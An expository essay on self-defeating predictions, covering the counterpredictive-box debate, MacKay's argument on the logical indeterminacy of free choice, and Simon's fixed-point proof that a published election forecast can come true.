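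Rummens and Cuypers had argued that no device could do the opposite of what an external predictor forecasts. The forecast is whatever the device will do, so the device would have to do the opposite of what it does. This argument works if an external predictor is defined as one that is always right. Gijsbers asks what happens if the predictor has to calculate its forecast.

The deadline matters here too. Suppose the outsider simulates the whole universe up to noon. To do the opposite of what the outsider predicts, the box would have to finish the same simulation before noon, including the part in which the box runs the simulation, and it cannot. One lamp or the other still lights at noon, and the outsider, who has unlimited time, sees which. So for events on a given date, Rummens and Cuypers seem right that an outsider with full information and unlimited time succeeds. Gijsbers is right about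 questions with no time limit, and about outsiders whose method is quick enough for the box to copy.

Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct, but denies that it underlies every version of the paradox, because in some versions the outcome is fully decidable. With the lamps, for instance, anyone who knows which button the predictor will press can say which lamp will light. Rummens also thinks the conditions in Gijsbers's example are too artificial to tell us much about how people respond to predictions. But he concedes that the idea of an external predictor is not very well defined, and that this is probably a good reason to drop it. The dispute is therefore partly about what to call "the" paradox. There is also a real disagreement about outsiders who have to calculate, but it can't be settled until someone says which methods the outsider may use and how much time it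 has.

Takács sides with Gijsbers. She complains that Rummens and Cuypers always treat the predictor and the agent as separate, when in her view the basic problem is self-prediction. In her example, a computer scans a man's brain and shows him on a monitor what he will decide. Reading the forecast changes his brain, so the forecast may no longer follow from his new state. If the computer corrects the forecast, reading the correction changes his brain again, and so on.

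She concludes that he cannot predict his own decision with certainty. But, as with the counter that goes up when its machine reads a message, disturbance alone does not make every forecast false. If Peter is about to order coffee and the screen shows "coffee", he may well order it anyway.

Syrakos also thinks that perfect self-prediction is impossible, but for lack of storage. To forecast itself completely, a computer would have to keep a picture of its entire future memory in its present memory, along with the forecasting program. This is an obstacle to forecasting every bit when the memory holds a lot of irregular data, but it matters much less for a single question, such as which figure the computer will output on Monday.

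### Is there a paradox at all?

Syrakos thinks the whole puzzle comes from the word "prediction". He imagines a row of five dominoes, with the first one about to topple. A heavy block can go in either of two slots beyond the last domino. In the near slot it props the last domino up, and in the far slot it leaves the domino room to fall. The predictor must signal "it will fall" by putting the block in the near slot and "it will stand" by putting it in the far slot. The predictor always fails. Without the word "prediction", the instruction is to put the block in the near slot and have the domino fall, or put it in the far slot and have the domino stand. Nobody would be surprised that this is impossible, or think it tells us anything new about determinism.

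The same change of labels works on the box. If somebody swaps the colours of the two buttons but leaves the wires alone, the predictor is always right. This seems to me a good reason not to find the box mysterious. But relabelling doesn't work on a person who understands what the buttons mean, because he would notice the swap and change his choice. Ismael allows for a creature that falsifies any revealed prediction of what it will do, whatever form the prediction takes. The creature's behaviour then depends partly on the convention that links a signal to its meaning, so relabelling the signals does not remove the conflict.

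Syrakos disagrees with Rummens and Cuypers less than his tone suggests, and calls their explanation mostly correct. All three agree that the box is deterministic and that the predictor cannot announce the right colour. Syrakos says this has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable, while Rummens and Cuypers say it rules out complete prediction from within. Both claims can be true if his is about what somebody could calculate and theirs is about forecasts that affect the world they describe.

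### Do the laws explain the failure?

Ismael argues that determinism doesn't guarantee that the predictor can succeed, because nothing inside a universe can know enough about it. In Newton's physics, one cannot predict the future from a list of every particle without also knowing that the list is complete, and no number of observations can establish that. In Einstein's special relativity, nothing travels faster than light. A burst of radiation that left the sun at 11:51 reaches the box shortly after 11:59, so it can affect the lamps at noon, but a predictor on Earth cannot know about it when pressing the button.

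These are real limits on prediction, but they do not explain why the predictor fails. Dorst objects that a predictor might guess correctly that its list was complete. It would then have all the information it needed, whether or not its guess counted as knowledge, and the box would still light the other lamp. He also imagines a small universe with simple laws and clear edges, which an inhabitant could explore completely. Even in our universe, thick shielding around the box would keep radiation from interfering with the lamps, and the predictor would still fail.

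Dorst prefers a solution that Ismael proposed in 2016 and later gave up. On the view that philosophers call *Humean*, after David Hume, laws of nature summarise everything that happens and do not make it happen. A predictor who thinks he knows the laws may then be wrong about them because his own failed prediction is part of the history they summarise. Dorst argues that if laws already exist and govern events, the predictor's error has no such explanation. He compares such laws to a stone tablet in your garden that lists everything that will ever happen. If you read the tablet and feed your reading into a counterpredictive device, you must have misread it, however carefully you looked. Dorst acknowledges that his own solution works only if there are as yet no facts about the future.

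This is a real disagreement about what laws are, but the box gives little reason to take either side. The tablet would record both that you press red and that blue lights, and you can read both statements correctly and then press red. You must have misread it only if you insist on pressing the colour it gives for the lamp. That puzzle does not arise for a predictor that calculates instead of reading tablets. Syrakos's computer cannot work out which button to press without first determining which button it will press, so it fails without being mistaken about the laws or suffering an accident.

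## MacKay on forecasts of a free choice

The box with two buttons makes every announced prediction false because somebody wired it that way. MacKay argued that a person choosing breakfast is in a similar position, even if they don't want to defy anyone. He published the argument in the journal *Mind* in 1960, in a paper titled "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice". He expanded it in his 1967 Eddington Lecture, *Freedom of Action in a Mechanistic Universe*, and defended it until he died in 1987.

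MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, addressed the common worry that if your brain follows physical laws, somebody who knew enough about it could predict your next decision, so your deciding seems to be an illusion. He imagined a "super-scientist" who could make this prediction, and argued that the forecast would be right for the scientist to believe but wrong for you to believe.

In his early article *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay credited Popper's 1950 paper with the basic logical point. Popper wanted to refute determinism, whereas MacKay granted it for the sake of argument and asked what would follow for human choice. MacKay thought nobody knew whether the brain is deterministic, and suspected that chance events sometimes occur in it.

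### Reading your own brain

MacKay needed to assume only one thing about the mind, that a person cannot come to believe something new without some change in her brain. In *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, Coghill (2023) describes the thought experiment MacKay built on this assumption. A "cerebroscope" is an imaginary instrument that shows every detail of a working brain. Suppose a woman points one at the part of her own brain that stores her beliefs, and the screen shows that part in state B. If she believes what she sees, she gains a belief that state B did not include, so that part of her brain is no longer in state B. When the screen updates, believing the new display changes her brain again. MacKay compared this to the howl of a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker.

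Someone watching the same screen in another room does not have this difficulty, because his beliefs are not stored in her brain. He can therefore have a complete and up-to-date description of her beliefs, but she cannot. MacKay then asked what this implies about forecasts of what she will do.

### Tea or coffee

Suppose Anna will choose tea or coffee at four o'clock. A minute earlier, a scientist in another room has a complete description of her brain, the laws that govern it, and a list of everything that will affect her during that minute. He calculates that she will choose tea. If he tells nobody, he will be right. MacKay accepted this, writing that such an observer could forecast your decision "as long as he kept quiet about it".

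Now suppose he sends Anna a note. She usually has tea out of habit. If she believed she was about to have tea again, she would feel she was in a rut and have coffee instead. If she believed she was about to have coffee, she would like the idea and have it. If she didn't believe the note, she would ignore it and have tea.

The scientist made his first forecast on the assumption that Anna had not read any note, so it goes out of date if she believes it. He can recalculate, allowing for her believing the note, and the new forecast is coffee.

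| Forecast in the note | If Anna believes it | If Anna does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Tea (takes no account of the note) | She has coffee, so it is false | She has tea, so it is true |
| Coffee (assumes that she believes the note) | She has coffee, so it is true | She has tea, so it is false |

MacKay asked of any such forecast whether Anna would be correct if she believed it and mistaken if she disbelieved it. If both are true, the forecast has an *unconditional claim* to her assent. If whether the forecast is correct depends on her believing it, the claim is only conditional.

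Let C(f, yes) be Anna's choice if she reads forecast f and believes it, and C(f, no) her choice if she reads it and doesn't. The forecast has an unconditional claim to her assent if C(f, yes) = f and C(f, no) = f. The tea forecast fails the first condition, and the coffee forecast fails the second. If Anna rejects the coffee forecast, she has tea, so she was right to reject it. She doesn't have to accept either forecast as inevitable. MacKay called a choice *logically indeterminate* when no forecast of it has an unconditional claim to the chooser's assent.

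MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, used eclipses to explain the word "unconditional". Anyone who accepts an astronomer's theory and data must also accept the date that follows from them, whether they like it or not. They may still doubt the theory or the data, and therefore the date. But Anna's belief in the eclipse forecast does not affect the eclipse, while her belief in a forecast of which drink she will choose may affect her choice.

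### Can the scientist allow for the note?

At first MacKay denied that anyone could produce a forecast like the one for coffee. In his early article, which used a choice between porridge and prunes, he argued that an observer who tried to allow for the effect of his forecast would then have to allow for the effect of that allowance, and so on without end.

In *Man as a Mechanism* MacKay made an exception for some parts of the brain. Reading a description of your own breathing might excite you and change its rate, but the scientist could calculate this effect and find a description that would be right once you had read it. He thought this couldn't work for the part of the brain that receives the description, because that part would already have to be in the state the description was going to produce.

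This does not follow, because the scientist only has to work out what state Anna's brain will be in after she reads the note, and her brain need not be in that state beforehand. The message "your counter stands at 5" allowed for its own effect in the same way. Fink makes this objection to both Popper and MacKay in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*. In classical physics, the disturbance a forecast causes obeys the same laws as everything else, so a good enough predictor could include it in the calculation.

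MacKay later accepted that such corrections were possible. This strengthened his argument, because it no longer depended on the claim that nobody can find a forecast that comes true when believed. The coffee forecast comes true if Anna believes it, yet she still makes no mistake if she rejects it.

Tinker, who defended MacKay in *God's Foreknowledge and Prophecy* (2004), used this point against the philosopher John Thorp. Thorp had claimed that in three of the four cases he considered, a person could believe a forecast of his own decision without making it false. Tinker replied that MacKay would have agreed, because MacKay asked whether the person *must* believe the forecast, not whether he *could*. This reply works against Thorp in cases like Anna's, but a forecast may also be true whether or not the person believes it.

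### Someone who will have tea anyway

Ben dislikes coffee and will choose tea whatever any note tells him. If he reads the forecast "tea", he will have tea whether or not he believes it. The forecast passes both of MacKay's tests, so it has the same claim to his assent as an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse.

Coghill gives a similar example. Someone who examined his brain at a hotel breakfast could predict that he would order the full English without beans. If they told him this, he would believe it, and it would be true.

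Ben's brain changes when he believes the note, so the scientist's description of his brain goes out of date, although the forecast of tea does not. MacKay's argument about complete descriptions still holds, and it doesn't depend on how brains work. Any complete description of Ben's beliefs at four o'clock must include whether he believes that description. If he believes it according to the description, he could make it false by disbelieving it, and if he doesn't, he could make it false by believing it. Either way, the description fails one of the two tests.

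In *Determinism and the Semidecidability of a Free Choice*, Feucht (1999) reduces the argument to forecasts that are only about belief. Suppose one note reads "You will believe this note" and another reads "You will not believe this note." The first is true exactly when Anna believes it, and the second exactly when she doesn't. Feucht calls the truth-value of the second indeterminate, but if Anna reads it and doesn't believe it, it is true and the scientist can see that it is, although Anna cannot correctly believe it.

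The argument about complete descriptions does not apply to "Ben will choose tea", because that forecast leaves out whether Ben believes it. If people who disbelieve a note do what they would have done without it, as Anna and Ben do, then the only forecast that can be true when they disbelieve it is the one the silent scientist would make. That forecast has an unconditional claim unless believing it would change their choice. So MacKay's argument covers Anna's choice of drink but not Ben's. It may also cover only some of one person's choices. For example, Anna may be easily swayed about drinks but not about whether to steal the teapot.

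MacKay seems to have seen this limit. In a passage from *The Clockwork Image* that Coghill quotes, he allowed that a description of your brain might have as strong, or almost as strong, a claim to your assent as to an observer's. The description could be "vague enough", or concern the distant future, or concern parts of the brain that believing it would not affect. A one-word forecast about a drink is very vague compared with a description of a whole brain.

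This also causes trouble for the way MacKay's early article distinguished voluntary from involuntary acts, which was to ask whether somebody could predict them to the person concerned. If somebody tells you that you are about to sneeze, you sneeze anyway. But he thought that when you are choosing between porridge and prunes, a prediction becomes "merely an invitation to choose how to act". On this test, Ben's choice of tea counts as involuntary, like the sneeze, even though he is doing exactly what he wants for a reason he could explain.

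A defender of MacKay could reply that Ben has the power to contradict the forecast but doesn't want to use it. If he cared enough about proving the scientist wrong, he would drink the coffee, whereas no amount of caring would stop the sneeze. This difference is real, but it exists because Ben's wishes control whether he drinks the coffee and not whether he sneezes, and we can explain that without mentioning forecasts.

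### Is the scientist's forecast true?

MacKay also concluded that the scientist's forecast was "valid" for the scientist but not "true", a conclusion that even sympathetic readers resisted. He held that a truth is something anyone would be right to believe, and Anna would be wrong to believe that she will have tea.

When MacKay presented *Man as a Mechanism*, an audience member, Major C. W. Hume, asked about a scientist who lies. The scientist works out that if he tells a man he will choose porridge, the man will choose prunes "out of cussedness", so he says porridge and privately predicts prunes. MacKay replied that the scientist could not claim that the man ought to believe what he was told, and that the private prediction would lose its validity if the scientist shared it.

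The philosopher C. J. F. Williams objected in 1960 that whatever is true for anybody is true for everybody. Coghill reports that Williams compared MacKay's forecasts with statements that a person is mistaken about something. If Anna thinks today is Tuesday when it is Wednesday, other people can truly say that she is mistaken. But she cannot consistently believe "I am mistaken in thinking that it is Tuesday," because once she realises it is Wednesday, she no longer thinks it is Tuesday.

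MacKay answered Williams in a short paper, *Logical Indeterminacy and Freewill* (1960). According to Coghill, he accepted the comparison up to a point, but noted that Anna can accept the correction in the past tense once it has changed her mind. He proposed calling the forecast valid for isolated observers and logically indeterminate for the person choosing until after the event, and keeping the word "true" for statements that fit Williams's rule.

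Williams's example still counts against this choice of words. Anna was mistaken about the day, even though she couldn't have believed at the time that she was. Similarly, it can be true that she will have tea, even if telling her so would make it false.

The philosopher John Watkins, writing in 1971, also wanted to avoid truths that hold only for some people. According to Coghill, he was an indeterminist who agreed with MacKay that free choices are indeterminate, but he tried to restate the argument using statements that are true for everyone. Fink finds his solution convincing and describes it as adding a clause about other conditions staying the same. In Anna's case, the forecast would be "Anna will choose tea, provided that nobody gives her a forecast." The scientist and Anna can both believe this, even after she reads a note, but she can't learn from it what she will do now that she has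 read one.

Coghill thinks Watkins failed and didn't see how important the condition was. But the condition removes the need for two kinds of truth. It also keeps what was right in MacKay's account, that the scientist can use the forecast to predict Anna's choice but Anna cannot.

Replying to Watkins and others in 1971, MacKay stated the limits of his claim. Anna has no reason to deny that distant observers may have correctly forecast both her choice and what she will believe when she makes it. MacKay wrote that someone who thought he could falsify such secret expectations would be "deluding himself". Coghill calls this an important concession, but MacKay didn't regard it as one, and cited passages from 1960 and 1967 in which he had already made the point.

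### The replies of 1970 to 1973

Much of the later discussion took place in the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science. In 1970 the journal published Landsberg and Evans's *Free will in a mechanistic universe?*, whose title recalls that of MacKay's 1967 lecture. MacKay replied to his critics in *Choice in a Mechanistic Universe* (1971), and Landsberg and Evans published an extension of their article in 1972.

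Also in 1972, John McDermott asked in the title of his paper whether someone is free because he knows that he doesn't yet know what he is going to do. Coghill thinks McDermott confused freedom with unpredictability. But the question is fair, since not knowing whether it will rain tomorrow doesn't make the weather free.

MacKay answered that Anna is not ignorant of anything, because what the scientist knows about her choice would not be knowledge if she had it. Fink disagrees with him most on this point. He thinks there is a fact about what she will choose and that she doesn't know it. Ben's case supports Fink, because Ben could learn the scientist's forecast and be right. Anna's case does too, because she could correctly believe the forecast with the condition attached. Her case is special because telling her the plain forecast would not remove her ignorance of what she will do.

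Others read MacKay as denying that choices have causes, or as contradicting himself. Coghill reports that Irving Thalberg took him to mean that future brain states are uncaused. MacKay had said the opposite, since the scientist calculates Anna's choice from its causes. In *Man as a Mechanism* he placed the gap in what she can correctly believe, not in the chain of causes.

In 1973 Larry de Witt argued that a hidden assumption made MacKay's position self-contradictory. MacKay replied in the pages that followed with *The Logical Indeterminateness of Human Choices*. His position is consistent, though it sounds contradictory when put as "the scientist is right to believe that she will have tea, but Anna would be wrong to believe it." The two halves describe different situations, since Anna has tea if she has heard nothing and coffee if she believes the forecast.

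### Does this make the choice free?

In *The Clockwork Image*, as Coghill quotes it, MacKay distinguished free agency from caprice, meaning behaviour that nobody could predict. He thought freedom required only free agency. On this view, a decision is up to Anna if it will not be made unless she makes it, if she is in a position to make it, and if no complete forecast already exists that she would be correct to accept as inevitable, and would be unable to falsify, if she knew it.

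The philosopher William Hasker thought this was not enough. In a 1978 exchange with MacKay, he argued that a scientist who intends to tell Anna his forecast will already have accounted for telling her in his calculations. Suppose he predicts that she will believe the note and choose coffee. If her brain is deterministic and he has calculated correctly, she will believe it. It is logically possible for her to disbelieve it, but she will not, so she does not seem to have the power to falsify the forecast.

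The blogger JLS (2011), in *Grice's "Indeterminacy"*, reproduces Tinker's account of MacKay's reply to Hasker. MacKay accused Hasker of confusing rational obligation with psychological capacity. The question was whether Anna would be mistaken to reject the forecast, not whether she could reject it. He argued that she would not be mistaken, because the forecast would be false if she rejected it.

MacKay is right that the scientist cannot prove to Anna that she will have coffee regardless of what she thinks of the note. But Hasker asked whether her opinion of the note is itself fixed, and in the deterministic world that MacKay grants, it is. So if freedom requires more than one possible future, MacKay's argument does not show that Anna is free.

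Hasker also complained that MacKay's criterion was a tautology. Tinker replied that it might be a necessary truth without being a tautology. Hasker was nearly right about complete descriptions of a person's beliefs, since such a description fails one of MacKay's tests simply because it includes whether the person believes it. But he was wrong about choices, because whether a forecast of someone's drink has an unconditional claim depends on the person, and the answer differs between Anna and Ben.

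Coghill believes he can repair MacKay's argument, which he says commits a modal fallacy. Suppose Anna's brain is in state B and the laws lead from B to her having tea. It is then necessary that *if* her brain is in B, she has tea. It doesn't follow that she necessarily has tea, because her brain might not have been in B. Coghill thinks MacKay confused these two claims when he called the outcome inevitable for the scientist. But MacKay's 1970 definition concerns only what someone must accept given the theory and the data, and the scientist's data include B.

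In Coghill's own version, telling Anna the forecast means that her brain is not in state B. The scientist's calculation relied on the law about B, so it no longer applies, and that law is compatible with either tea or coffee. But her brain is in some other state, and in a deterministic world that state also determines which drink she has.

Logical indeterminacy is also compatible with some clear losses of freedom. Suppose that a hypnotist has secretly caused Anna to reach for coffee whenever she believes that she is about to have tea. The table stays the same, so her choice is still logically indeterminate, although it now comes from a compulsion. MacKay could reply that she is not in a position to decide. That seems right, but then this part of his definition, rather than logical indeterminacy, is what rules out her case.

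Major Hume also asked whether one could create an analogous situation in a computer program. MacKay answered that the logical part could be reproduced, but that a computer handles only symbols for beliefs, so the question of whether they are true *for the computer* does not arise. His answer implies that the logic in the table is not enough to make something a responsible agent.

MacKay had a more direct argument for responsibility, which did not depend on forecasts. The physicist Arthur Eddington had suggested that unpredictable atomic events might sometimes affect human decisions. MacKay thought such events might help the imagination by putting a new idea into someone's head, but would not make a decision more responsible. If Anna's choice had no connection with the state of her brain while she weighed the alternatives, it would be irrational. A close connection helps to ensure that the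 person who chooses is the one who considered the reasons. Fink agrees that chance would make a decision arbitrary rather than free, and thinks freedom lies in a person's ability to examine her wishes and act on her lasting interests.

Fink accepts part of the idea that the future is open. While Anna deliberates, she has to treat tea and coffee as alternatives, because if she already knew which she would choose, she would have nothing left to decide. He suggests that someone given a true forecast of her own choice might still put it out of her mind and go back to weighing the reasons, though he admits this seems "a little schizophrenic".

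Ben's case is simpler because he can accept the scientist's forecast, and may even know that it is certain. He still has to order the tea. If he decided not to bother because the forecast would come true anyway, he would be forgetting that it is a forecast of what he will choose. MacKay wrote that a person can rightly believe that he has a decision to make and that it won't be made unless he makes it. This applies to both Ben and Anna, even though only Anna's choice is logically indeterminate.

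## The proof that a published election forecast can be right

MacKay asked whether Anna would be mistaken to reject a forecast of her own choice. A published election forecast has to meet a weaker standard, because it is right if the vote matches it, whether or not readers believe it. Some social scientists in the first half of the twentieth century doubted that a forecast could meet even this standard if enough people read it and cared about it.

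### Morgenstern and the detective

Morgenstern worked on his 1928 book about economic forecasting at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service tried to forecast American business from three curves, called A, B and C. According to Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern dismissed the curves because he thought an economy was too complex to show regular patterns. Better statistics might have answered that objection, but he also wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", a problem that better statistics could not have solved.

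Morgenstern illustrated this with a chase from Arthur Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes is taking the train to Dover, and the criminal Professor Moriarty is after him. If Holmes expects Moriarty to be waiting at Dover, he should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out and wait there instead, so Holmes should stay on the train, and Moriarty can work that out too. Morgenstern called this "an insoluble paradox". He thought the problem was worse in an economy, where many people are guessing at one another's guesses.

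*Morgenstern on the Methodology of Economic Forecasting*, a 1929 review in the Journal of Political Economy, ranked Morgenstern's book among the rare ones that can give a field "an entirely new orientation". Despite his doubts, Morgenstern directed the Austrian Institute for Business Cycle Research from 1931 to 1938.

### Merton's bank

Morgenstern worried about forecasts that make themselves false, whereas Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, worried about false ones that come true. He imagined a sound bank in 1932 where two dozen factory workers queue at the counters because they have heard a rumour that it is insolvent. The queue frightens other depositors into joining it, and by the end of the next day the bank really is insolvent. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof that he had been right.

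Merton was mainly interested in racial prejudice. White trade unionists believed that Black workers were natural strikebreakers and kept them out of the unions. Thousands of the excluded men, who needed jobs, then took the places of strikers, and the unionists saw this as confirmation of their belief. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, because Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions admitted Black workers.

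He mentioned self-defeating forecasts only in a footnote, where he called them "suicidal" prophecies. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) notes that Popper later called the self-fulfilling kind the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek king whose father abandoned him as a baby because of a prophecy, and so helped to fulfil it.

A sceptic could use Merton's example of the bank and Morgenstern's of the detective to dismiss any forecasting result, because publication might have made a good forecast fail or a bad one come true. Merton himself did not claim that accurate forecasting was impossible.

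### The sceptics' argument

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) places the problem in a wider quarrel over whether the social sciences can work like physics. Critics who thought they could not often argued that research on people interferes with what it studies, and so makes accurate prediction impossible. Their case is strongest if we allow the pollster perfect knowledge of the voters, because then nobody can blame her failure on poor data. It runs as follows:

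1. A pollster who works out that a candidate will get 48% cannot simply print 48, because readers will react and the candidate will get something else.
2. If she works out the new result and prints that, readers will react to the new figure, and the result will change again.
3. Each correction makes another one necessary, so the corrections never end.
4. Therefore there is no figure that she can print and be right.

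The pollster in the first town, whose corrections went back and forth between 48 and 50, was in just this position.

In 1954 Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, answered this argument in a paper called *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*.

### Simon's model

Let P be the share of the vote that the newspaper prints for a candidate, and V the share he then gets. If voters react to each printed figure in a definite way, we can write V = f(P). The response function f covers everything that happens between the printing and the count, including who reads the newspaper, who believes it, who feels sorry for the predicted loser and who stays at home. Simon did not need to know why voters react as they do.

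Suppose that the candidate would get 48% if there were no forecast, and that voters show a mild bandwagon effect:

f(P) = 0.48 + 0.2(P − 0.5).

A printed 50% changes nothing. For every point below 50 in the newspaper, the candidate loses a fifth of a point. If the pollster prints 48%, he loses 0.4 points and gets 47.6%. To find the forecast that comes true, set f(P) equal to P:

P = 0.48 + 0.2P − 0.1, so 0.8P = 0.38 and P = 0.475.

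A printed 47.5% is 2.5 points below 50 and costs the candidate half a point, which takes him from 48% to 47.5%.

If voters instead show an underdog effect of the same strength, the slope reverses and f(P) = 0.48 − 0.2(P − 0.5). Printing 48% then gives the candidate 48.4%, and the self-consistent forecast is about 48.3%. The table shows what happens in each town if the pollster repeatedly replaces her forecast with the result it would have produced.

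| Attempt | Bandwagon: printed | Bandwagon: result | Underdog: printed | Underdog: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48 | 47.6 | 48 | 48.4 |
| Second | 47.6 | 47.52 | 48.4 | 48.32 |
| Third | 47.52 | 47.504 | 48.32 | 48.336 |
| Fourth | 47.504 | 47.5008 | 48.336 | 48.3328 |

The corrections go on forever here too, but each is a fifth the size of the one before, and after two or three the difference is too small to be worth printing in a newspaper.

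The same algebra works for any straight-line response. Let e be the candidate's share without a forecast and b the slope, which is 0.2 in the bandwagon town and −0.2 in the underdog town. The self-consistent forecast P* then satisfies

P* − ½ = (e − ½) / (1 − b).

The left side is the candidate's distance from 50% in the newspaper, and e − ½ is his distance from 50% in the pollster's private forecast. With b = 0.2, a private deficit of 2 points becomes a published deficit of 2/0.8 = 2.5 points. With b = −1, as in the first town, it becomes 2/2 = 1 point, so the newspaper prints 49%.

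As long as b is less than 1, both distances have the same sign, so the accurate public forecast predicts the same winner as the private one. Printing the private forecast, however, can change the winner. If b is −1.5 and the private forecast is 48%, printing 48% raises the candidate's share to 51% and he wins, whereas printing 49.2% results in 49.2% and he loses.

### The proof

Simon's result holds even if voters' reactions do not follow a straight line. The response function f only has to meet two conditions. First, it must turn every share from 0 to 1 into a share from 0 to 1, which it does because its output is a share of the vote. Second, it must be *continuous*, meaning that its graph has no jumps, so a small enough change in the printed figure causes at most a small change in the vote.

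To prove it, consider the amount by which the vote exceeds the forecast, g(P) = f(P) − P.

If the newspaper prints 0, then g(0) = f(0), which cannot be negative because a vote share cannot be below 0. If it prints 1, then g(1) = f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive because a vote share cannot be above 1. If either value is zero, that forecast comes true. Otherwise g is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since f is continuous, so is g. By the *intermediate value theorem*, a continuous function that is positive at one end of an interval and negative at the other is zero somewhere in between. At that point f(P) − P = 0, so f(P) = P.

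Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present this as a pencil puzzle. In a square, the horizontal axis is the published forecast and the vertical axis is the vote. Every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right is a forecast that comes true. The puzzle is to join a point on the left edge to a point on the right edge without leaving the square, lifting the pencil or touching the diagonal, which is impossible wherever the two points are.

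The proof depends on the requirement that shares stay between 0 and 1. Suppose a candidate always gets two points less than the newspaper prints, so that a forecast of 48 percent gives him 46. If this rule held for every forecast, none would be accurate. But it can't hold below 2 percent, because his share would be negative. If he instead gets no votes whenever the newspaper prints 2 percent or less, a forecast of 0 is accurate. The theorem guarantees that an accurate forecast exists, but that forecast may be a strange one.

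Continuity matters because a jump can carry the graph over the diagonal without touching it. Suppose that a candidate gets 52% if the newspaper prints anything below 50, and 48% if it prints 50 or more. Every figure below 50 is too low, and every figure from 50 up is too high. These voters behave much like the box that lights the lamp of the other colour. The box's predictor is always wrong because there is nothing between red and blue. If the box had a dial from 0 to 100 instead of two buttons, and set the brightness of a single lamp to 100 minus the reading on the dial, the predictor would be wrong at every setting except 50, where the brightness would also be 50.

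An electorate is made up of whole people, so its response to a forecast must have some jumps. Some of Simon's later critics thought this invalidated his proof.

### Where the regress goes wrong

Simon could grant the sceptics that publishing 48 makes 48 wrong, that every correction provokes a new reaction, and even that the corrections never end. All of this is true in the first town, but the sceptics were wrong to conclude that no figure is right, because a forecast of 49 would be. Repeatedly replacing the forecast with the result it would produce is one way to look for an accurate forecast, but it can fail even when one exists. A pollster who knows how her voters respond can instead solve f(P) = P.

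A weaker reply to the sceptics is that an endless chain of reactions can have a finite total. In *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Rochberg (1967) imagined the American president announcing that he expects share prices to fall sharply. Some investors believe him and sell. Some of these investors also expect other believers to sell, some of those expect others to have thought of this too, and so on. If a fifth of the investors at each stage go on to the next, and each stage causes selling in proportion to its numbers, the total is 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + ..., which adds up to 0.25. Rochberg admitted that his model was crude, since nobody can sell the same shares twice.

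The bandwagon town works the same way. The candidate starts 2 points behind, the first round of reactions puts him another 0.4 points behind, the next 0.08 and the next 0.016, and the total approaches the 2.5 points of the self-consistent forecast. But this reply fails in the first town, where the reactions alternate between 2 points up and 2 points down, so their sum never converges. Simon's theorem covers that town as well, because it does not require the sum to converge.

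A published forecast can still be right if voters see through the adjustment. Suppose that the newspaper in the first town prints 49, with a footnote explaining that the pollster privately expected 48 and has allowed for her readers' sympathy. If voters react only to the private figure, the candidate will get 50 whatever headline figure appears above that footnote, so the response function is flat. A pollster who knows this can print 50 above the same footnote and be right. The theorem covers any reason voters might have for reacting, including suspicion of pollsters, provided that they react in a definite and continuous way.

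### Holmes, Moriarty and a million voters

Morgenstern's detective story is harder to answer than the pollster's regress. Holmes wants to avoid Moriarty and has only two stations to choose from, so, like the box with two lamps, he takes whichever one Moriarty does not name.

Morgenstern eventually helped to solve the paradox himself. The Nazis dismissed him from his posts in Vienna in 1938, and he moved to Princeton, where he worked with the mathematician John von Neumann. Their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) uses the same chase, and Friedman reports that Morgenstern saw it as a natural outgrowth of his 1928 book. In their solution each man leaves his choice partly to chance. Given the values they assign to the outcomes, Moriarty should go to Dover with a probability of 60%, and Holmes should get off early with the same probability. Moriarty could print his 60% in The Times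 without harming himself, because Holmes would find both stations equally good bets and have no reason to change his plans. The paradox was insoluble only as long as each man had to pick a station outright, and probabilities supply the values between the two.

Morgenstern was also wrong, in the case of polling, to think that more people make the problem worse. A single voter who always defies the newspaper behaves like the box, and any forecast of his vote becomes false once he reads it. But suppose that a million voters each change their minds at a different printed figure. When the figure moves slightly, only a few of them switch, so the total hardly moves and comes close to the continuity that the proof requires.

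### More than one number

In an election with three candidates, a forecast gives three shares, and voters' reaction to any one of them may change the other candidates' results. Suppose that without a published forecast A would get 42%, B 33% and C 25%, and that voters react to a forecast in two ways. Some of C's supporters don't want to waste their votes, so C loses half a point to B for every point by which his published share falls below 30%. Some of A's supporters dislike landslides, so A loses half a point to B for every point of A's published lead over B.

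If the pollster prints her private forecast, A loses 4.5 points because of his printed lead of 9, and C loses 2.5 because of his printed share. The vote is then 37.5 for A, 40 for B and 22.5 for C, so B wins an election that A would have won if the newspaper had printed nothing. The forecast that comes true is 41 for A, 39 for B and 20 for C. With that forecast, A loses one point because of his printed lead of 2, C loses 5, and B gains 6. The pollster could not have found this forecast by adjusting one candidate at a time, because B's share depends on what she prints for all three.

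The pencil puzzle no longer applies here, and Simon used *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem*, which the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer had proved early in the century. The theorem concerns a set C of points in a space with any finite number of dimensions. C must be bounded (it does not stretch to infinity), closed (it includes its own edges) and convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). Every continuous function g that maps C into itself then leaves at least one point y of C where it was, so that g(y) = y.

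Every possible forecast for three candidates is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for a unanimous vote for A, for B or for C. The triangle meets all three conditions, so if voters react continuously, some forecast of the three shares comes true. The same holds for ten candidates, where the triangle becomes a nine-dimensional figure. If any of the conditions is dropped, the result can fail. A ring, for example, is not convex, and a quarter turn moves every point on it.

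Popper's man drawing a plan of his room gives an everyday example of a fixed point. If he lays the finished plan flat on the floor of his rectangular room, one point on the plan lies exactly on top of the spot it represents. The function takes each spot on the floor to the place where the plan shows it. The plans within the plan, each smaller than the last, close in on the fixed point.

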